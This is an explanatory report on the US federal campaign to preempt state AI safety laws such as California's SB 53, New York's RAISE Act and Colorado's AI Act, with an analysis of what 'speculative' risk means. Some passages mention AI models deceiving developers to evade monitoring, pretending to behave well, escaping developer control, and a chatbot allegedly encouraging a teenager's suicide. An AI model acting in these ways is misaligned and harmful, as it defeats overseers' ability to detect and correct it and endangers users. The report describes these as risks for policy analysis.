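# Speculative Risk and Present Harm: The US Federal Case Against State AI Safety Laws

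## State AI safety laws and the federal effort to override them

Congress has passed no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI), and states have passed their own laws. Since 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has been trying to stop or override some of them. The dispute is partly about which level of government should regulate AI and partly about evidence. California's statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, aims to prevent disasters. A draft executive order leaked in November 2025 dismissed the basis for that law as a "purely speculative suspicion". Federal officials also objected to a Colorado law that addresses a more ordinary problem, software that treats job applicants, tenants or patients unequally.

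### How states and Congress share power

A US state can legislate on almost anything that affects its residents' health, safety or welfare, unless the federal Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but its power over commerce between the states covers most of what a technology company does. Congress and the states can therefore regulate the same product. Where their laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority. This displacement of state law is called preemption. The law firm Ropes & Gray distinguishes two main forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly supersedes state law. It is implied when it follows from the federal law's structure and purpose, for instance because a state rule would obstruct Congress's goals.

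Congress also chooses how much state law to displace. It can set a national minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones standing, known as floor preemption, or it can forbid states to depart from the federal rule in either direction. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, and found that it rarely takes over a whole policy area and usually replaces the state laws it removes with a federal rule. When Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967, it still let California seek a waiver to keep its own. Congress also has a constitutional reason to supply a federal rule. The Supreme Court, they note, has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates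 private actors there.

An executive order is much weaker, because it is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Ropes & Gray point out that it cannot preempt state law by itself, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress has authorised. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

Even if a state law conflicts with federal law, companies have to obey it until someone raises the conflict in court and the court rules against the state. A company can raise the conflict as a defence when a state tries to penalise it, or sue beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. The federal government can also sue, as can another state if it can show an injury of its own.

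Federal lawyers can also challenge a state law on constitutional grounds, even if it conflicts with no federal statute. The most likely ground is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from unduly restricting trade across their borders. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubted that this argument would help the government much. The Supreme Court has recently recognised that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects people outside the state, and most state AI laws do not favour local developers over outsiders.

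### The laws in dispute

Most state AI laws are narrow. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 laws in 41 states in 2024. Many covered sexual deepfakes or AI in political advertising, and some did little more than set up a study group. The national debate has centred on a handful of broader statutes. California's and New York's address catastrophic risk, while Colorado's addressed discrimination in decisions about people.

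California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a more ambitious bill on extreme AI risks. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

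The enacted text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53* (2025), covers very few companies. It applies to anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

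A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, which the statute defines by a threshold of deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident. The company must also explain what it does when a model has such capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work) from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

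Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report has to give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months by default, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of their models. Those summaries stay confidential.

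A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of what counts as an incident involves actual harm, such as an injury after the developer loses control of a model. But the statute also requires developers to report a warning sign when nobody has been hurt. A model's deception of its own developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside any test designed to provoke it.

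SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 sets no safety test that a model must pass and gives no official the power to block a release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, explains this design as a response to uncertainty. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose those precautions, and collects evidence for later policy.

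SB 53 also lets California's emergency office designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is about as strict as the state's or stricter, and a developer that meets the federal standard then satisfies the state's reporting requirement too. The law itself preempts local regulation by barring California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

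New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. The version that Fu and Phillips-Robins described in September 2025 would have barred the release in New York of models that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

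The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the computing and revenue thresholds, and it contains no ban on "unreasonable" releases. New York is stricter than California in a few places:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The clock starts when they determine that one has occurred, or when they learn enough to reasonably believe so.
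- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules. Large developers pay its costs.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company, which it must renew every two years.
- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment the figures were $10 million and $30 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster records in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

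By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting frontier AI oversight, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As it stood in June, the Illinois bill required an independent auditor to check whether developers comply with their own policies, a requirement the other two states' laws lack.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, meaning cases where an AI system causes unlawful unequal treatment of, or impact on, a protected group. The Act also set extensive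 documentation duties for developers and called for assessments of the risk of bias.

Courts have long dealt with discrimination, but they usually find liability after it has happened, and usually against the employer or landlord. As Fu and Phillips-Robins observe, Colorado's law imposed duties on developers before anyone had used their systems. In this respect it was much like California's law, which also required precautions before any harm occurred.

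The Colorado Act never took effect. Legislators pushed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026, after a legal challenge and heavy industry criticism, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It instead sets rules on notice, record-keeping and human review where automated tools materially influence a decision about someone. These rules start on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

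So in early December 2026 only California's of these three laws is in force. New York's and Colorado's replacement are due within weeks.

### The federal attempts, 2025–2026

The first attempt went through Congress. In mid-2025 Republicans put a provision in their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general, many consumer organisations and members of both parties objected, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. At the end of the year House Republicans tried to attach a moratorium to the fiscal 2026 defence bill and failed again, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) recounts.

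The White House meanwhile prepared to act alone. The draft order that leaked in November carried the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". On 11 December 2025 Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Since the order could not repeal state laws, it set federal agencies to work against them:

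- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish an evaluation that identified "onerous" state laws and picked out those the task force should look at. It had to cover laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose or report information in breach of the First Amendment, the Constitution's guarantee of free speech. SB 53 consists largely of duties to disclose and report, although Colorado's is the only state law that the order singles out.
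- In the same 90 days the Commerce Department was to make states with laws on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, namely the money not meant for building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state rules on what models output.
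- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption statute for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI.

The plan depends heavily on the Commerce evaluation. States lose broadband money only for laws that the evaluation identifies, and the communications commission's deadline runs from its publication. The evaluation was due on 11 March 2026, but it is unclear whether the department ever published it. Three months after that deadline, Marc Levy of the Associated Press mentioned the list of laws only as something Trump had ordered (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026).

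Levy also found no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to sue a state over an AI law or to withhold money. However, the Justice Department did join a lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 Act, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. The threats do not seem to have deterred many legislators. There were more state AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans.

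By then the administration had gone back to Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House released a four-page framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to spare state laws against fraud and those that protect children and consumers. In June two House members, one from each party, circulated a draft bill that came closer to the usual pattern, in which Congress sets federal rules in place of the state laws it preempts. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states for three years from targeting the development of AI models, as Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Leading Democrats and Republicans both attacked it.

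Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports 256 House seats for the Democrats and 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. The Democrats take control in January 2027, and any preemption statute will need their votes. Democrats in both chambers had already announced a bill in March 2026 to repeal the December order, but Trump can veto such a bill, and neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override him.

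## What the federal government has said against state AI laws

Federal officials have made three complaints about state AI laws: that the danger is unproven, that the laws cost too much, and that states are the wrong bodies to pass them. An official can make any one of these complaints without the others. For example, someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may still want Congress, rather than California, to write the rules.

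The federal complaints also differ in authority. The December 2025 order is government policy. The draft that leaked three weeks earlier never became policy, and an adviser's remarks in an interview have no official force. The phrase "purely speculative suspicion" appears in the draft but not in the order Trump signed.

### Vance in Paris

The administration was suspicious of AI safety rules before California enacted SB 53. Seven months earlier, in *Remarks* to the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He was addressing foreign governments, and the burdensome laws he described were European. He mentioned no American state. He said that smaller firms faced endless compliance costs or massive fines under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that some had blocked European users.

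Vance argued mainly that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He promised an AI action plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary" approach. The plan came out that summer and listed deregulation first, as the NPR reporter Huo Jingnan points out in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

Vance also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", but he did not claim that the dangers were imaginary. He ended by comparing AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable in the right ones. He promised to keep hostile governments from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Safety concerns did not all "go out the window", he added, "but focus matters".

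He was more suspicious of companies that ask for safety rules. When a "massive incumbent" does so, he said, politicians should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. The usual name for this worry is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The draft order used the phrase "regulatory capture" nine months later.

### The draft order and the signed order

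On 18 November 2025 Trump complained on Truth Social, his social network, that "overregulation by the States" was threatening AI investment. The next day his administration circulated the six-page draft, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. A White House spokesperson told Politico that "discussion about potential executive orders is speculation".

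The draft and the signed order both open with a section headed "Purpose", which sets out the president's reasons and imposes no duties. Much of it is the same in both. The United States is in a race with its adversaries, AI companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it, and one "minimally burdensome" national standard should replace fifty state ones. The differences are in the case against the states:

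| Subject | Section 1 of the draft | Section 1 of the signed order |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 is "complex and burdensome" and rests on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk | No mention of California or of catastrophic risk |
| Supporters of the laws | "Sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" incited them | No mention |
| Colorado | The law may make developers build "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into models and may force false results | The law is an example of "ideological bias" and may force false results |
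| Patchwork | States have introduced over 1,000 AI bills, and the most restrictive states can dictate national policy | Fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups |
| Interstate commerce | No mention (it appears only in section 3, as a ground for lawsuits) | State laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" |

In the draft's sentence about California, the drafters object to both the law's burden and the evidence behind it. They did not explain why they called the suspicion speculative or say what evidence would have satisfied them. They also objected to "subjective safety standards" that hold back development. That is an odd description of SB 53, which lets each company write its own precautions and sets no test for a model to pass.

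The draft went further than Vance on regulatory capture. Vance had told politicians to ask whom a safety rule would benefit, while the draft flatly accused people it did not name. Even if the accusation about their motives were correct, it would not settle how large the risk is.

The attack on SB 53 would have had some practical effect if Trump had signed the draft. The drafters told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that conflicted with "the policy set forth in section 1", the section containing the attack. The signed order, published in the Federal Register, instead requires the department to compare state laws with section 2, a single sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI through a minimally burdensome national framework. It also limits the search to "onerous" laws and adds exceptions to the planned preemption statute, such as one for child safety.

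The reason for these changes is not public. Trump left out the claim that catastrophic risk is speculative but did not disavow it, so the omission is weak evidence that the administration had come to take the risk seriously.

The arguments that remain in the signed order are about cost and who should regulate. They would apply even if everyone agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe, because a start-up has to check fifty sets of rules whether or not the rules are wise. But the point about start-ups is a weak objection to SB 53, because the law's heavier duties fall only on large companies.

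The complaint about bias is that users would get less accurate answers. Trump wrote in December 2025 that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results". The law had not taken effect then, and it never did, so nobody had seen it distort a model. The White House was acting on a predicted harm, much as California's legislators had.

The signed order's First Amendment objection to disclosure laws does not depend on whether the risk is real, so SB 53 is still exposed to it. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department had published its evaluation on time and had flagged laws in California, Colorado and New York. But it quoted nothing from the evaluation, and the later Associated Press report leaves it unclear whether the evaluation was published.

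David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto until late March 2026, was involved in nearly every step of the order. His public remarks resemble the signed text more than the draft. The Next Web reports that he complained of "50 different states regulating this in 50 different ways" and of "blue states trying to insert their woke ideology in AI models". He thought Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination raised "very serious First Amendment concerns". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he also criticised California's frontier law for adding to the patchwork. These complaints are about cost, state authority and free speech, and none of them depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

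### The memo against Utah's bill

In February 2026 the White House tried to stop a bill in Republican-controlled Utah. House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, came from Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican who had worked at Google. The bill was similar in design to SB 53. According to The Next Web, it covered developers that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations and capped penalties at $1 million. It would have required companies to review catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state's AI office, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

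Fiefia's bill would also have required companies to assess harms to children and publish child protection plans, which SB 53 does not. He told KUER that his inspiration was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The bill therefore addressed a harm that a family said had already happened, in addition to possible future catastrophes.

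A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to the majority leader of Utah's Senate. In it, the office says it is "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

The memo gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the White House thought the risks unproven, the duties too costly or Utah the wrong regulator. A source told Axios that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no amendment that would satisfy them. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that security was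 the real motive. He pointed out that Sacks had pushed for looser controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China, which Toscano thought a far greater danger than Fiefia's bill.

The memo was also in tension with the administration's promise to spare child safety laws. Trump had promised only that his advisers would not ask Congress to preempt such laws, and the order does not stop officials from lobbying against a bill. But according to an opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026), which accused the White House of breaking a compromise, Sacks had gone further and assured conservatives that the administration would not use its new powers against child safety rules.

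Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, replied that regulation "should be left to the states". He conceded that developing a model to compete with China was "one thing", but said he would get involved once companies started selling sexualised chatbots to children in Utah.

On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, organised and published the letter. The legislators praised Trump's AI policy but objected to "officials seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states". They described the threatened bills as "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs" and at protecting young people. They argued that such state action was "fully consistent with conservative principles". So they rejected the complaint that states are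 the wrong regulators and treated the risks at the labs as a proper subject for legislation.

Despite the letter, the majority leader of Utah's House moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". The same article, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, describes a similar outcome in Florida, where the speaker of the state House refused to bring up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported and said that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

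### The March 2026 framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 20 March 2026, contains the fullest official case against state regulation. It is a list of recommendations to Congress that states the administration's policy but has no legal force.

The White House still complains about cost, asking for preemption of state laws that impose "undue burdens". It now also argues that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is "inherently interstate" and bears on foreign policy and national security. SB 53 is an obvious target, although the White House did not name it. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, thinks the law's duty to publish and follow a safety framework is more vulnerable to preemption than its duty to report incidents, because the framework covers how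 a company develops its models, while incident reports also concern models already in use.

The White House did not call catastrophic risk speculative anywhere in the framework. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand the capabilities of frontier models and have plans to "mitigate potential concerns". Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, later explained that the agencies need "the expertise and the skills" to evaluate the models. The request would make little sense if officials thought the models had no dangerous capabilities to find. But it is also very limited. Kraus observes that this single recommendation has to cover both cyber and biological threats, and it would put no safety duty on developers beyond consulting with the agencies. The White House also told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules.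 The framework would end states' power to regulate AI development without providing a comparable federal safety rule to replace theirs.

Two further limits on the states are more relevant to laws like Colorado's. The first is that states should not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. For instance, employers must obey discrimination law whether or not they use AI to reject applicants, but Colorado's 2024 Act would also have required yearly impact assessments from those that did. The second is that states should not penalise developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. This hardly affects SB 53, which penalises developers for their own failures to publish, report or keep to their plans.

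Kratsios suggested in an interview that the administration would go further and stop states from "banning particular verticals", meaning lines of business. He was reacting to a New York bill that would make companies liable if their chatbots practised professions such as law without a licence. Kraus notes that Nevada and Illinois have already applied their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots. The framework does not mention professional licensing, so this is Kratsios's reading of it.

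The White House listed three kinds of state law that Congress should leave alone:

- "laws of general applicability", including particular laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud;
- zoning laws that decide where AI infrastructure goes;
- rules for a state's own use of AI, for example in policing and public education.

The first exemption may be narrower than it looks. Lawyers sometimes use "general applicability" for laws that do not single out a particular activity. Kraus explains that if the White House meant that, a state could still prosecute someone for AI-generated child abuse material under its ordinary criminal law, but a child safety law written specifically for AI companies could be preempted. Fiefia's bill was such a law. This reading would also conflict with the December order, in which Trump protected "State AI laws" on child safety.

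Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the leading Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, supported the framework. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules, and Cruz has his own bill to create them. His support puts him in agreement with the administration on cost and on who should regulate, but doesn't show what he thinks of catastrophic risk. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was more guarded and said that the framework "identifies key areas to address". Lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticised the call for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

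### The legal case against Colorado

The Justice Department took the federal objection to Colorado's 2024 Act to court on 24 April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit that Musk's company xAI had filed against the state on 9 April. The department argued that the Act compelled developers to discriminate, in breach of the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. If that is right, the state's remedy is unlawful no matter how much algorithmic discrimination there is. On 27 April the court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the Act, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

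The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a different theory in the policy statement that Trump's order required. It proposed the statement on 1 July after a 2–0 vote, nearly four months late and after Colorado had replaced its law.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, an old rule against misleading customers. AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to answer accurately and do what the user wants. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim is therefore deceiving its customers. The FTC's example is a developer that slants factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes are not deception, but a company may break the law if it misstates how often its system makes them.

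The FTC then applied this to the states. If a state makes developers liable when their systems produce unequal results for different groups, a developer might adjust its model's outputs to even out the results. The FTC considers this deceptive if the developer does not tell users, even if the developer did it to comply with state law. The FTC Act has no clause that expressly displaces state law, so in its press release the FTC (2026) relied on implied preemption, arguing that a law like Colorado's gives way "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". It acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" its Act, but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

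The proposal lets a developer pursue aims other than accuracy if it tells users so prominently and persistently, which weakens the case for preemption. The developer can often comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC's policy by disclosing what it has done. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts that states will make this argument. It adds that the FTC could respond that Colorado's law obstructs federal policy by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court had ruled on the theory when the FTC published the proposal.

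The FTC argued that the state's remedy makes AI less accurate and that a state may not require deception. Like the Justice Department, it did not base its case on doubts about whether algorithmic discrimination happens. The FTC's argument has little bearing on frontier AI laws such as SB 53, which require companies to publish and report information but not to change what a model outputs. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the FTC also does not object when companies design their systems to prevent cyberattacks.

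The Electronic Privacy Information Center told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) grouped it with the December order and the March framework, none of which is a statute, as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws.

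## What makes a risk speculative

The November 2025 order does not define "speculative". A critic who calls a harm speculative may mean that it has never happened, that nobody can quantify it, that it depends on too many assumptions, or that it is unlikely. Evidence that answers one of these objections may not answer the others. A few terms from safety engineering and decision theory help distinguish them.

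### Harm, hazard, risk and uncertainty

Harm is damage or loss, but people disagree about which kinds count. Safety engineers mostly look for physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to show that frontier models are safe. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, also includes adverse effects on fundamental rights. The difference matters for laws like Colorado's. If a company's software rejects an applicant because of her sex, she loses a fair chance at a job. That loss is harm under the wider definition but may not be under the engineers' definition.

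A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of petrol, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the word for events. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. By these definitions, a model's deception of its own developer, one of SB 53's "critical safety incidents", is a hazard rather than an incident, because it need not hurt anyone.

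Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. A 1% chance of an accident that would kill 200 people has an expected loss of two deaths. Risk analysts began using "risk" to mean expected loss after an influential 1975 study of nuclear reactors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007).

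Uncertainty here means that there is no agreed probability. Decision theorists say that people choose "under risk" when they have the relevant probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they lack some or all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, only textbook cases such as fair dice are purely decisions under risk, and most real decisions fall somewhere in between. A manufacturer can get the failure rate of an old component from its service history, but for a new type it has to rely on experts' estimates. Uncertainty is not itself a danger. A walker may not know whether grass snakes are poisonous, but there is no risk of poisoning because they are not.

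### Four meanings of "speculative"

Any risk concerns something that may not happen, so in a loose sense every risk is speculative. Critics who use the word as an objection need a narrower meaning, and there are at least four:

- unprecedented: the harm has not happened yet;
- unquantified: nobody can give it a reliable probability;
- assumption-laden: it will happen only if a long chain of assumptions holds;
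- improbable: it is unlikely to happen.

None of these implies any of the others. Nobody has died on a motorway that opened this morning, but engineers can estimate from similar roads how many people will, and some deaths over the years are close to certain. The United States used nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, and few forecasters think another nuclear war is very unlikely, but they can't agree on a probability. A rocket launch depends on thousands of parts working, but most launches succeed, and engineers can estimate the odds from a long record. A crash on any one airline flight is very unlikely, but crashes have happened and insurers can price the risk.

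The motorway example also shows that whether a harm is "unprecedented" depends on how narrowly one describes it, since people have died on other motorways. In 2024 a California Assembly committee described the aim of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, as preventing catastrophic harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

A frequentist, who estimates probabilities from how often events have happened, may assign zero probability to a harm that is missing from the data, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A Bayesian starts with a prior estimate and revises it as evidence comes in, so a harm that nobody has observed can still have a probability above zero. A regulator who assigned zero probability to unobserved harms would treat every new technology as risk-free at first.

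The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no one can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

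That describes the forecasts fairly, but it does not make the risk small. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, argues that nuclear war forecasts have the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, yet governments still prepare for one.

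A prediction that depends on a long chain of assumptions deserves more suspicion, because each doubtful assumption makes the outcome less likely. If a disaster requires ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all ten happening is about 11%. If each step is 99% likely, it is about 90%. So critics have to show that particular steps are unlikely, not just that there are many of them. They also have to consider other routes to the same disaster, because each one adds to its overall probability.

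Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the tacit assumptions behind claims that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They think such speculation gets in the way of regulating AI's harms, and they want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor object that an AI that took orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a big one. They also doubt that developers would be unable to catch a model that was only pretending to behave well.

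"AI as Normal Technology" defines a speculative risk as one where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle the question. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and more measurements resolved the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation today will reveal whether it is coming. By this definition, a speculative risk can be well quantified and can still warrant further investigation, as a 2% chance of an asteroid impact does.

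The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. It argues that someone with perfect foreknowledge would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of 0% or 100%, and that everyone else has to work with incomplete facts. This goes too far, since research clearly can settle some questions and not others. AI catastrophe involves both kinds, though. Experiments may show whether models tend to deceive their developers, but they can't show whether a company under commercial pressure will ignore the warning.

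People can also have good evidence for suspecting a danger without having proof of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a new chemical whose toxicity tests are inconclusive. The results give scientists reason to suspect that it harms people, but they are too weak to include in a textbook. The chemical's risk might be speculative in all four senses above. The order's phrase "purely speculative suspicion" may mean that California had no evidence at all, which is a separate and much stronger claim.

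### Four AI risks compared

Federal and state officials have argued over harms of very different kinds. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended state laws on two of them in a single sentence when he wrote to congressional leaders two days after the draft order leaked. The California Attorney General's letter (2025) mentions "AI-induced catastrophic harms" and children's "potentially deadly interactions with chatbots". The four meanings apply unevenly to such cases:

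| Case | Has it happened? | Is there a reliable number? | How many assumptions does it need? | Is it improbable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool in use rejects more women than equally qualified men | Yes | Yes, if the employer's records are available | Few | No |
| A chatbot encourages a user's self-harm | Families allege it | No | Few, but the cause of the harm is hard to establish | In one conversation, yes; over a year of them, probably not |
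| AI helps someone make a biological weapon that kills many people | Not in any publicly known attack | No | Several | Disputed |
| An AI agent escapes its developer's control and causes a disaster | Models have deceived people, but without a known disaster | No | Many | Disputed |

A hiring tool already in use is the least speculative case. But Colorado's 2024 Act imposed duties that applied before anyone used a system, when bias is still a prediction. Engineers can treat that predicted bias as they treat other risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) lists biased output from a language model as a hazard to score for severity and likelihood.

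Even after the tool has caused harm, the harm may be visible only in statistics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and passes 300 men but only 240 women. At the men's rate, 60 more women would have passed. But the tool rejected 760 women, and 700 of them would have been rejected even at the men's rate. We can infer from the records that about 60 women were rejected because of bias, but not which ones. The probability that any given rejected woman was among them is about 8%.

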